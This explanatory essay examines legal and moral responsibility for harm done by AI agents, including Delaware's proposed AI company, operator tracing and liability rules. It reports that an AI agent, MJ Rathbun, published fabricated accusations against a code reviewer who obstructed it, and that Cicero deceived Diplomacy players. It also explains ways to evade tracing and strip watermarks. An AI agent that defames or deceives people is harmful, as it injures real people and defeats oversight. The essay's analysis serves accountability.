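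Tracing also fails when everyone was careful. Suppose 10,000 people each take every reasonable precaution and run an AI agent that still has a one in 10,000 chance of seriously defaming somebody in a given year. The chance that at least one of the agents does so is about 63%, yet nobody would have done anything worse than take a very small risk. Matthias was right that such cases exist, although they are much rarer than his argument implies. A legislature could still make people compensate the victim without deciding that they did wrong.

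### Several gaps, or none

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the debate has conflated several problems. The examples in the table are not theirs.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame or punishment | A careful operator's AI agent libels somebody |
| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain to the people affected why it happened | An operator has no idea why the AI agent attacked a reviewer |
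| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to citizens | A council's AI agent publishes a false notice about a resident |
| Active responsibility | People who see it as their job to prevent the harm | An operator never thinks of the AI agent's blog as something the public reads |

These gaps need different remedies because compensation for a lost job and an explanation of what happened can't replace each other. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers and institutions to keep AI systems under "meaningful human control". This means a system should respond to the relevant human reasons, and at least one person involved should understand both what it can do and their own responsibility for it.

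Their distinctions also help separate what is new about AI agents from what isn't. Nobody answered for the attack on Scott Shambaugh for six days because the operator was hiding. An anonymous human blogger would have left Shambaugh in the same position.

Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He treats responsibility as a set of practices, including judging someone's character, demanding an answer and imposing a penalty. Even if nobody is a suitable target for all of these, people can usually do something, such as demand reasons from the company that built the system, or correct or restrict the system itself.

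Tigard is right that people can usually respond in some way when a machine causes harm. But restricting an AI agent is closer to repairing a lift than to blaming a person. People who blame someone usually want something back, such as an explanation or remorse. MJ Rathbun published an apology but left the attack online. A model that has just received a stream of complaints is likely to generate an apology whether or not anything in the system resembles regret.

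It is also unclear what blaming MJ Rathbun would mean. The name referred to some saved files, an account, and models from several companies, which the operator switched between. Other people used the same models and had no complaint about them. Deleting the files would have ended MJ Rathbun without changing any of the models, and retraining a model would have left the files unchanged.

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher argues that when something causes serious harm, people tend to look for somebody who deserves to suffer for it. As robots cause more of the harm, people will do this more often, but the robots and their makers may not deserve punishment. Danaher calls this mismatch a retribution gap, and compensation doesn't close it. He warns that the public may punish a scapegoat or lose trust in the law. He also notes that people who already think retribution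 is a poor reason to punish might welcome the gap as a chance to move the law away from it.

Danaher is partly predicting how people will react, and the prediction seems plausible for deceptive media. When Ars Technica printed invented quotations, readers could be angry with its reporters and publisher. Someone angry about an AI agent's post may blame whichever person's name turns up, whether or not that person could have prevented it.

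### Can there be a lie without a liar?

Philosophers have traditionally defined lying as saying something you believe to be false to make somebody else believe it. Some drop the intention to deceive, because a witness can lie while knowing that nobody in court believes him. But they still usually require the speaker to think the statement is false. On either definition, the night nurse's kettle review is a lie only if the AI agent has beliefs. The seller didn't lie, because he never read the review.

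Researchers who test AI systems have looked for definitions of deception that don't depend on whether software has a mind. In *AI Deception* (2024), Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues call a system deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs in others while pursuing some goal other than the truth. One of their examples is Cicero, which Meta trained to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to trick England, and then promised to support England. Observers don't need to know what Cicero believed to see that the false promise helped it win.

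This definition covers the nurse's review if the AI agent regularly invents customers to sell kettles. A single invented accusation is harder to classify. If the agent makes up damaging details whenever somebody obstructs it, the pattern is deceptive. A one-off factual error in a summary of someone's career misleads readers but isn't deception in this sense.

Francis Rhys Ward, Francesco Belardinelli and colleagues keep intention in their definition of deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), but define intention through behaviour. Roughly, a system intends an outcome if getting that outcome is what makes it choose one action over another. It believes a statement if it acts as though the statement were true and would act differently if it had observed that the statement was false. It deceives someone when it intentionally causes them to believe something false that it doesn't believe.

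An investigator could test an AI agent against this definition. Suppose the agent has accused a code reviewer of taking bribes. The investigator could run it again with a note in its files proving that the reviewer took none. If it still makes the accusation, it isn't treating the accusation as true. In another run, the investigator could tell the agent that everyone already believes the reviewer took bribes. If the accusations then stop, that suggests the agent was making them to produce that false belief. If they continue at the same rate, the agent may just be filling out a story, which would be fabrication without deception.

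The result would affect how the software should be repaired. Better fact-checking might stop fabrication, but an agent that makes accusations because they are effective could use the same facts to make its accusations more convincing. The result would matter less to the reviewer, who needs the accusation withdrawn either way.

*ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024), by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argues that a language model's output is bullshit even when it happens to be correct, because the model is built to produce plausible text and has no concern for truth. The term comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech by people who don't care whether what they say is true, unlike liars, who have to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. The paper calls bullshit "hard" if it is meant to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, and "soft"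 if it isn't.

The description fits an accusation that a model makes up to suit an angry blog post. It fits less well when developers have trained the model to give correct answers and the AI agent looks things up before it writes. MJ Rathbun searched Shambaugh's real contributions and mixed what it found with inventions, so the truth had some influence on the result.

Frankfurt's idea fits the operator better, because the operator is a person and can fail to care. Someone who lets an AI agent publish accusations without ever checking them is indifferent to whether they are true. Frankfurt thought this indifference damaged the truth more than lying does. The actual malice test is more lenient towards it, since a person who doesn't care may never have doubted the accusations.

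### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

A thing doesn't need a mind to be a legal person. A company can own property, make contracts and pay damages because the law treats it as separate from its owners. American law doesn't recognise AI agents as persons, so Shambaugh couldn't sue the agent MJ Rathbun. But a proposal in Delaware would put an AI agent in charge of a company that people could sue.

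More than two million companies have their legal home in Delaware, according to the local news site Spotlight Delaware. In July 2025 the state set out plans for an AI "sandbox", a supervised trial in which businesses can operate under relaxed rules. Delaware News (2025) noted that this would require legislation. In June 2026 a state committee proposed a 36-page bill, drafted for the Delaware General Assembly as *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026).

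The bill would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. Its manager would be an AI agent that worked without routine human supervision and kept a signed record of everything it did. The AIC would have exactly one owner, called the member, who would choose the agent. If the company lost its manager, the member would have 30 days to appoint a new AI agent and would have to run the company until that agent took over.

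The company would be the legal person, so the AI agent itself still couldn't be a defendant. However, the bill makes the manager "an agent of the AIC" in the legal sense, reversing the usual rule that software can't be a legal agent. It also presumes that the AI agent and the company know any fact the software holds or can derive from its training, and that the AI agent intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions.

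Those presumptions could help someone who sues over unread text, because they give courts a starting point for deciding what the company knew, which was disputed in *Starbuck*. But it isn't clear that they would apply in a defamation case, and they couldn't replace the proof of actual malice that the Constitution requires from public figures.

AI agents already manage businesses without this arrangement. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna sets prices, hires staff and posts monthly updates to the shop's blog. If Luna libelled a competitor, the competitor would sue the people or the company behind the shop. An AIC would put another company between the competitor and those backers.

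### Who would pay?

Suppose the kettle seller's business forms an AIC to do its marketing, and the AIC's manager publishes a false claim that a rival's kettles catch fire. The rival could sue the AIC and collect from its assets. Under the Delaware General Assembly bill, the member wouldn't be liable merely because it owned the AIC. The rival also couldn't argue that the AIC was the member's instrument or legal agent if the AIC had adequate capital when it published the claim.

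The member would lose this protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law", or if it let the AIC do business that it knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. The bill's definition of a willful violation is unusually broad and includes conduct that the violator should have known was of a prohibited kind. The bill also preserves liability under other laws for the member's own conduct, so the rival could still argue that the seller's business carelessly instructed or supervised the AI agent. But the rival would lose the simpler argument, similar to the reasoning in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, that the AI agent's words were the seller's own.

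The bill leaves it to Delaware's Secretary of State to set the minimum capital an AIC must hold. The AIC must have at least that amount in cash or close equivalents, and its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than that amount. It must also be able to pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its kind of business. It may buy insurance but doesn't have to.

The member must also add money whenever the AIC falls short, and the AIC's creditors can enforce that duty. This could clash with the liability shield. Suppose the minimum is $100,000, the AIC has $150,000, and the rival wins $1 million. The AIC would then need more than $1.1 million in assets, so the member would apparently have to put in at least $950,000. But under the same bill, the member does not have to pay the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the member. A court would have to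 decide which provision prevails, and therefore whether the shield protects the member from a large judgment.

The people involved could have a further layer of protection. The bill generally allows an individual to own an AIC, but only an organisation can apply to the sandbox, so an individual would first have to form a company to own the AIC. Even if a court made that company pay as the AIC's member, the individual could still rely on the company's ordinary limited liability.

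### A public register and private records

The Secretary of State would chair the committee that decides which companies to admit. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each test could run for up to 24. Applicants could ask for exemptions from particular state rules, but criminal and consumer protection laws would still apply.

The bill would require an AIC to tell its counterparties who its member is, that the test is temporary, that the state doesn't endorse it and where to complain. The bill defines counterparties as organisations that do business with the AIC, so a person whom the AIC defames would receive no such notice. Applicants must describe the risks to outsiders, but the committee would have to judge their plans mainly by how well those plans protect counterparties.

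The public record would show the AIC's purpose, its member's name and an address for legal papers. Records that companies submit to the committee, including regular reports and complaints, would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, so a journalist couldn't use a records request to find out how often an AIC had made false accusations. Quinn reports that this exemption has raised questions about transparency. Companies would have to keep their own records for at least two years after the test, and a claimant could seek those through a lawsuit. The committee would publish a final report, but could choose whether to publish anything before then.

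Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that the new entity would make an AI agent's conduct "visible, traceable, and accountable". John Nay founded Norm Ai, the company leading the public-private partnership behind the framework, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, would run the programme. Stan (2026) points out their joint authorship in *Delaware AIC*, and it is a reason for caution. Spotlight Delaware adds that company taxes and fees provide about a third of the state's revenue, and that Patibanda-Sanchez described a new type of company as a "huge benefit" to it. Confidential reports would make it harder for outsiders to tell whether this financial interest had affected her decisions on admission or capital.

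On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, for documents about the plan. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Comer wanted details of safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that his inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI programmes. Meyer's office said it was reviewing Comer's letter. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the liability shield too generous and said its supporters hadn't adequately justified it.

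No AIC exists yet. On 19 November Quinn reported that the bill was still a draft that nobody had introduced in the General Assembly. Legislators don't expect to consider it until 2027, and it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

### A defendant with money

The best reason to make an AI agent's business a legal person is that a claimant would have somebody to sue and money to collect. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez call this a "defined target" for responsibility and damages. Such a business would need an office and a representative in Delaware to accept legal papers, so a claimant wouldn't have to work out which of several people had instructed the AI agent. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez also argue that a ban would drive autonomous businesses offshore, out of reach of American courts.

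The weakness of the first argument is that a claimant can already sue the company or person who runs a business, even if an AI agent makes the decisions. An AIC adds a defendant, but its member gains protection from liability in return. Spotlight Delaware quotes the bill's main drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, comparing that protection to what any limited liability company offers. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the managers of an ordinary company are people who can be liable for wrongs they commit themselves. Replacing them with software removes some of the defendants whom limited liability doesn't normally protect.

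In *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant accept that a legislature could make an AI system a legal person, since legal personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that the law can grant separately. But they warn that people could use artificial persons to avoid liability, and that those harmed might have nobody else to pursue. They compare this with the International Tin Council, which several governments set up to stabilise the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. English courts held that the Council was a separate legal person and that its member states didn't have to pay its debts.

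Delaware's capital rules address part of this objection, but a company with too little money can also be less careful. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose an AIC has $50,000 and a 2% chance each year of publishing something that does $500,000 of damage. The expected damage is $10,000 a year, but if the member can lose only the AIC's capital, its own expected loss is $1,000. Paying $3,000 a year to have the posts checked would be worthwhile if it prevented most of the damage, but the member would save money by not doing it. Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer that had to cover the whole loss would have a reason to charge more for unchecked posts.

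Damages can't deter the AI agent itself. Its developer might train it to avoid costly lawsuits, or to obey the law for its own sake, but the developer would have to choose to do so, because a court judgment doesn't train the agent. Deterrence has to work through people who stand to lose something. Making the AIC pay deters the member only up to the amount the member can lose.

Separate personhood might also give the member a new defence under Section 230, which protects users who repost what someone else provided. An AIC, unlike an AI agent, would clearly count as someone else, so the kettle seller's business could raise this defence after reposting the AIC's false claim about the rival. A court might find that the business had helped to develop the claim through its instructions, but the rival would have to win that extra argument.

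An AIC would be most useful against a business that is willing to register, put up capital and keep records. MJ Rathbun's operator used an invented name and stayed anonymous even after coming forward. Someone like that has little reason to enter a real name on a public register and put up capital for a blog.

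## How can the person behind an AI agent be found?

MJ Rathbun's operator came forward after six days, but did so voluntarily and anonymously. Every rule that makes operators pay depends on identifying them. Anonymity also weakens their incentive to be careful. In the earlier example, it was worth spending $5 to read a post that would otherwise do $20 of expected harm. If only one victim in ten could identify the operator, the operator's own expected loss would fall to $2 a post, and an operator who cared only about money would stop reading the posts.

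Shambaugh called MJ Rathbun, the AI agent that attacked him, "untraceable". While its operator was still silent, he asked anyone running OpenClaw to check whether the agent was theirs. Because a stranger could have claimed it, he wanted the real operator to send him a unique key and post the same key from one of MJ Rathbun's accounts. This would prove that the sender controlled the account, but it would not prove their name.

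### Suing John Doe

A victim can start by asking the site that hosts the post who is behind it. Sites rarely name a customer voluntarily, so in the United States the next step is usually to sue an unnamed defendant, whom lawyers call John Doe:

1. The victim files the claim and asks the judge for permission to demand records before any defendant has appeared.
2. The victim sends the host a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. It asks for the account's email address, payment details and IP addresses, the numbers that identify the internet connections somebody used to log in.
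3. Further subpoenas go to the email service and to the internet provider or cloud company that controlled those IP addresses, which may be able to match them to a customer.
4. If the evidence suggests that this customer ran the account, the victim puts their name on the lawsuit.

Judges don't approve these subpoenas automatically, because American law protects anonymous speech. In *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court required claimants to try to notify the anonymous poster, identify the exact statements and produce evidence for each part of the claim. The judge then weighs the claimant's need for the name against the poster's right to stay anonymous. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted a simpler version of this test in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a case about blog posts attacking a town councilman. It didn't require public figures to prove actual malice at this stage,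 since a claimant can hardly show what an unknown person believed. The same reasoning should help someone who can't yet show how carelessly an operator supervised an AI agent. Shambaugh could have used his own records to show that some details were invented, but a judge would probably not order the operator identified over a statement that he was insecure.

English courts can make a similar demand through a Norwich Pharmacal order, named after a case from the 1970s. The order requires a company that has become mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing, even innocently, to disclose who did it.

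An operator can easily avoid being traced by opening the account with a throwaway email address and logging in through a service that hides their IP address. The host may also have deleted its logs by the time a subpoena arrives. An AI agent's operator often has an account with a model company too, but the victim has to know which company to ask, and no company is involved if the operator runs a downloaded model on their own computer. American subpoenas have no direct force over a foreign host, so the victim must ask a foreign court for help while the time limit for suing at home keeps running. In most states, that limit is between one and three years for defamation.

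*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing methods of investigation are good enough for individual incidents, and that the problem is repeating them for every incident. That may be true for a company with a security team, but a private person may find even one investigation impossible because the legal fees can exceed any damages.

### Searching the model company's logs

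The evidence that would identify an operator is often split between two parties. The victim sees what the AI agent did, but not whose model it used. The model company records every call and the customer account behind it, but doesn't see what happened afterwards. Chocron and colleagues illustrate this with a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its own tests. Nobody knew that OpenAI's test had caused the attack until the two investigations connected.

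Chocron and colleagues propose connecting the two records with a "canary", a distinctive piece of content placed where the AI agent will read it. An authorised body, perhaps the police or a platform's abuse team, could send the agent a message containing a reference code such as RMA-7T4Q19. The agent's software passes the message to the model, so the code ends up in the model company's logs. The authorised body then gives the code and a narrow time window to each model company, which searches its logs for a matching account.

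This might have worked on MJ Rathbun, which kept answering comments on GitHub for days. Investigators would have had to ask every company whose models the operator used, but they would have needed only one match.

A careful operator could destroy the code by having other software paraphrase every message before it reaches the model. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use combinations of ordinary properties, such as a caller's mood, topic and habits of speech, which paraphrasing leaves mostly intact. An AI agent that ignored these properties would do its job badly. The authorised body secretly picks *k* properties from a long list, and the model company looks for sessions that contain at least *m* of them.

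Suppose each property occurs in 10% of ordinary conversations, independently of the others. The chance that an ordinary conversation has at least four of five chosen properties is about 0.046%, so a search of 10,000 conversations would turn up about four or five innocent ones. If the company requires at least eight of nine properties, fewer than one such search in a thousand would turn up an innocent conversation. Real properties aren't independent, since angry callers tend to complain about similar things, so the true error rates would probably be higher.

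Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection of simple codes when the operator isn't trying to hide. They tested the method on synthetic conversations, web pages and hacking exercises, which are tidier than a model company's live traffic. The method can't trace an AI agent that posts once and shuts down, because the agent is no longer running to read the canary, and it doesn't cover models that operators run themselves. A match identifies only an account, which may belong to a reseller or to somebody whose login the operator stole.

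The same technique could unmask a journalist who uses an AI agent for research. Chocron and colleagues propose that model companies accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis and keep records of them for audit. A judge's approval would be a better safeguard when the request comes from a private company, which may have its own reasons for wanting the person's name.

### Labels, provenance data and identifiers

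Proposals to make AI agents traceable often run together three tools that do different jobs.

| Tool | What it tells people | What it reveals about the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Label | That AI made the content | Nothing |
| Provenance data | Which tool made or changed the content, and when | Usually nothing |
| Agent identifier | Who answers for the AI agent | A name, or a way for a court to get one |

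Shoppers would have learned from a label on the night nurse's review that no nurse wrote it. Provenance data (a record of where media came from and how it was made or altered) might have shown which model wrote it. To find the kettle seller, they would have needed an identifier.

Platforms can add labels when users declare that they used AI, or when software detects a watermark, a hidden pattern in the content. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described a way to watermark text in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). As the model picks each word or word fragment, the software uses a secret key to divide the model's vocabulary into two lists and nudges the model towards one of them. Anyone with the key can count how many words come from the favoured list. If the lists are equal in size, 200 words of unmarked text should have about 100 from the favoured list, and the chance of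 140 or more is less than one in 100 million. But a 20-word review with the same 70% share would prove little, because unmarked text of that length would reach that share about 6% of the time.

Another model can remove a text watermark by rewriting the passage. Image watermarks are small changes to the pixels. They may survive cropping or compression, but software that redraws the picture can remove them. An operator who runs an openly available model can leave the watermark out.

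The main standard for provenance data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The tool that makes an image records what it did, calculates a short numerical fingerprint of the file, and signs both with a secret key. A viewer can check the signature and recalculate the fingerprint to detect any later change to the picture or the record. The record can still be lost, because a screenshot doesn't include it and platforms can remove it when they process an upload. The signature normally belongs to the company that made the tool, so it can prove that an image came from OpenAI's software without showing who asked for it.

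An agent identifier uses the same kind of signature to trace an AI agent to its operator. A trusted organisation checks the operator's passport or company registration and issues a credential that links them to the agent's key. The agent signs its posts with that key, and a website checks the credential before accepting them. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) includes the owner's identifier as part of an AI agent's identity. It classes a fingerprint of the model's weights as only a partial identifier, since many agents can run the same model. An operator can lose the credential if someone steals the key, or avoid it by having the agent post from an ordinary account as though it were human.

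### How often do the labels appear?

In March 2026, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* tested five platforms that had promised to label AI content. Indicator used tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI to make more than 200 images and videos, then posted them.

| Platform | Share of AI content it labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each |
| YouTube | About half |
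| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images |

All the platforms except Instagram had improved since an audit the previous October, when they correctly labelled 169 of Indicator's 516 posts.

Much of the failure comes from poor coordination between companies. *AI disclosure on social media*, by the news media standards body IPTC, explains that Meta's tool marks its images in a metadata field that IPTC defines. Instagram recognised some of those images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models, though.

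These results probably overstate how often labels would catch deliberate deception, because Indicator used mainstream tools whose makers had promised to cooperate. An operator who wanted to deceive people would choose a tool that leaves no mark. The audit also covered only images and videos, so it did not test how well a label would survive on a false review or a blog post.

Checking a suspicious image by hand isn't much easier. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, published in August 2026, found that seven of 13 companies had no dedicated public detector for their own content. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own tool.

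### Which laws identify a person?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires developers to build AI systems that tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and to mark generated text, images, audio and video so that machines can detect them. Operators must label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

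The Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act, delayed only one of these duties, giving generative systems already on the market before August until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* gives a further date, 2 February 2027, for making watermark detection work across systems. A voluntary code of practice from June 2026 sets out how companies can comply. Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that the code generally calls for developers to use several layers of marking, which should help when a file loses one.

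Article 50 doesn't mention the operator's name, but the European Commission says in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) that developers must design AI agents to disclose both that they are artificial and "the person on whose behalf they are acting". The Commission's examples include coding agents and social media bots, so they fit software like MJ Rathbun.

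That reading would help victims a great deal, but the guidelines aren't binding, and a court might decide that they add a duty the Act doesn't contain. They also concern AI systems that can have a two-way exchange with people. MJ Rathbun's comments on GitHub clearly qualify, but it is harder to call a blog post or a kettle review an interaction. OpenClaw's developers could argue that their software isn't a complete AI system until somebody connects a model to it, since the European Commission exempts open-source components. The operator of a hobby project has no labelling duty, because the Act excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, even if they post deepfakes on social media.

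Publishers needn't label AI-written text on public matters if a person has reviewed its substance and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. This exemption encourages them to have somebody who will answer for the text. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* says the reviewer must be identifiable and that a quick skim before publication isn't enough.

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on AI content that could mislead the public, and hidden metadata that includes the name or code of the company that provided the AI service. Platforms must look for that metadata and label content as AI-made if they find it, or as suspected AI content if they detect only traces. The rules also prohibit maliciously removing labels. They don't require a label to name the user, but Chinese law separately requires online services to verify their users' real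 identities. The authorities can therefore often find the user even though readers can't.

California's bot law, in force since 2019, is much narrower. According to a California Assembly analysis, it bans using a bot to mislead Californians about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. An operator can avoid liability by disclosing that the account is a bot, without giving a name. The law also requires intent, so it may not cover a kettle seller who never asked for a fake nurse. The attack on Shambaugh involved neither a sale nor an election, so it probably falls outside the law too.

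The state's newer AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text. Since 2 August 2026, companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users have had to embed hidden data about the system and the date of creation, offer users a visible label and provide a free detector. State authorities can seek $5,000 for each day of a violation, but victims can't sue under the Act, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) points out. Legislators have since amended the Act through SB 1000. According to a California Assembly analysis written before the bill passed, it would extend the Act to every generative AI system.

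California deliberately kept the user's identity out of these disclosures. The original version of Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.2* prohibits the detector from showing personal provenance data, which could point to a particular user. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must show people the provenance data attached to content and must not knowingly remove it, but the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) exempts them from keeping or displaying personal information. This protects ordinary people who edit their holiday photographs with AI, but someone harmed by a deepfake will still need a subpoena to identify the user behind it.

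### Tying AI agents to their owners

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggested giving each running instance of an AI system its own identifier, to which people could attach information such as its history of incidents. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and other colleagues added "identity binding", which links an AI agent or its actions to a legally recognised person or company. A website could then refuse to deal with agents that have no such link.

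*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls the link between an AI agent and a human "thin" identity. It distinguishes this from "thick" identity, which means deciding where one AI agent ends and another begins. Thin identity is enough to find MJ Rathbun's operator, because the search doesn't require deciding exactly what MJ Rathbun was.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose the most ambitious of these plans, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). They point out that existing protocols can confirm that an AI agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Under AULA, an independent registry would tie each agent to at least one identified person or company. Each agent would carry machine-readable legal terms, and software would check the agent's actions against them as it worked. The responsible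 person or company could also withdraw the agent's authority.

Companies that trade with each other have good reasons to use a system like AULA, since each wants to know who will pay if an order goes wrong, but someone who wants to publish attacks anonymously has no good reason to use it. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of AULA's limits, and these participants matter most for deceptive media.

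A platform could try to solve this by accepting posts from AI agents only if they are registered. But an unregistered agent can open an ordinary account and pretend to be a person, as the night nurse did. To keep such agents out, the platform would have to check that every other account belongs to a human, which could lead to identity checks for everyone.

### Would registration end anonymous speech?

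In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets in Ohio opposing a school tax. Some were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and the state fined her $100 because campaign literature had to include the name and address of whoever issued it. The Supreme Court struck down the law in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). It held that leaving out a name is an author's choice about what to say, and that anonymity protects people with unpopular views from retaliation. Ohio wanted to prevent fraud and libel, but its law also covered leaflets that were entirely true.

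Someone like McIntyre today might use an AI agent to write and distribute her leaflets, and a law requiring the agent to display her name would be much like Ohio's. The objection to such a law is weaker for advertising, which the First Amendment protects less. It is also weaker for operators who have no message of their own and never read what the agent posts, although the people running a registry couldn't identify those operators in advance.

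Supporters of registration can reply that the name needn't be public. In an escrow system, a trusted body holds the operator's identity and releases it only under a court order. Kilian and Petrank showed how to do this with cryptography in *Identity Escrow* (1998). A website can check that somebody registered is behind an account without learning who, while a separate key can reveal the name. A registry and a court could each hold half of that key, so that neither could identify anyone alone. English defamation procedure has a simpler version, which lets an author give a website their name but withhold it from the victim.

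American case law on this point is mixed. In *Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation* (1999), the Supreme Court rejected a rule that people collecting petition signatures must wear name badges, partly because the collectors already had to file a sworn statement with their names, which exposed them less to harassment on the spot than a badge did. But in *Watchtower Bible v. Village of Stratton* (2002), it struck down a rule that people must get a permit from the mayor's office before going door to door for a cause. Having to give your name can discourage you from speaking even if only an official sees it, and escrow doesn't remove that problem.

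Escrow also creates a store of names that somebody can steal or misuse. South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities from 2007, although users could still post under pseudonyms. In 2011 hackers took the personal data of about 35 million people from two popular services, and the following year the Constitutional Court struck the requirement down. In a country without independent courts, escrow would give dissidents little protection, because the government could look up the names whenever it liked.

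John Doe lawsuits already work a little like escrow. The host holds whatever details the customer gave, and a judge decides whether to release them. Registration would mainly make those details more accurate, so a legislature could start with AI agents that sell things or deal with the public for a business, where accurate records would harm free speech least. That rule would cover the kettle seller but not MJ Rathbun's operator, who was running a hobby project and selling nothing.

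## How should liability be divided when several parties contributed?

The model developer, the agent-software developer and the platform may all have contributed to an AI agent's false post, so identifying the agent's operator doesn't settle how much of the damage the operator should pay for. Defamation or fraud law determines whether the post was legally wrongful, and three other bodies of law affect who pays for it.

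| | Agency law | Product liability | Platform law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The operator, as employer or principal | The developer of the model or of the agent software | The platform, but only if it loses its immunity |
| What the claimant must prove | That a legal agent committed a wrong while doing the job or with the principal's authority | That a defect caused the harm, which in the US usually means showing that a safer design was available | In the US, that the platform helped to create what made the post unlawful; in the EU, that it knew about the post and didn't act |
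| Harms covered | Whatever the underlying wrong covers, including damage to reputation | Mainly bodily injury and property damage | Whatever the underlying wrong covers |
| Where it fails | Software can't be a legal agent, and it has no fault for the operator to answer for | Damage to reputation and purely financial loss | American immunity survives a complaint, and a platform without immunity may still have done nothing wrong |

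Someone who has lost only their reputation usually has one realistic claim, that the operator was careless in publishing the post. The other parties' liability becomes relevant when there is another kind of harm, or when a company stands between the operator and the software.

### Sharing one loss

Suppose a jury awards a claimant $100,000 and puts 60% of the blame on the operator and 40% on the agent-software developer, but the operator has disappeared. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect the whole sum from either party. The developer would pay $100,000 and be left with a $60,000 claim against the missing operator. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share, so the claimant would get only $40,000, from the developer. Many American states mix the two rules, for example by making a defendant jointly liable only if it bears more than half the blame.

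The choice between these rules determines who bears the loss when an operator is missing or broke, which is likely to happen often with AI agents. Joint liability protects the victim, who had no control over what happened. It can also be harsh, because a company that was 5% to blame may have to pay everyone's share.

A model bill on product liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would allow joint and several liability across developers, distributors and deployers, with shares based on what each contributed to the harm. It would also cancel contracts that shift the liability of a frontier developer (one that builds the most advanced models) onto other businesses. Such a contract doesn't bind the victim, but it can require a small marketing firm to reimburse a model company for damages. Some shifting makes sense because the firm may know more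 than the model company about how it uses the model, but there is less reason for it when the fault was in the training, which the firm couldn't inspect or change.

### Three invented cases

A retired surveyor sets up an AI agent to comment on local planning applications and lets it publish to a blog without approving each post. The agent falsely accuses an architect of bribing a council officer, and she loses a $40,000 commission. Volunteers wrote the agent software and give it away.

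Agency law doesn't help her, because no person or company stood between the surveyor and the post. Product liability doesn't cover harm to her reputation or the commission. In the United States the blog's host is immune even after she complains, though a European host would risk losing its exemption if it ignored her notice. That leaves the surveyor, and her case against him is good, because he could have taken a minute to read a post that accuses a named person of a crime. In practice liability isn't divided, so he owes her the full amount and she gets nothing if he has no money.

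In the second case, a mattress company hires a marketing firm, and the firm's AI agent posts 400 reviews from nonexistent customers. Agency law is more useful here because the firm can be the company's legal agent. If the company asked for invented reviews, it authorised them. If it asked only for "more five-star reviews", it will probably argue that the firm was an independent contractor whose methods the company had no right to control.

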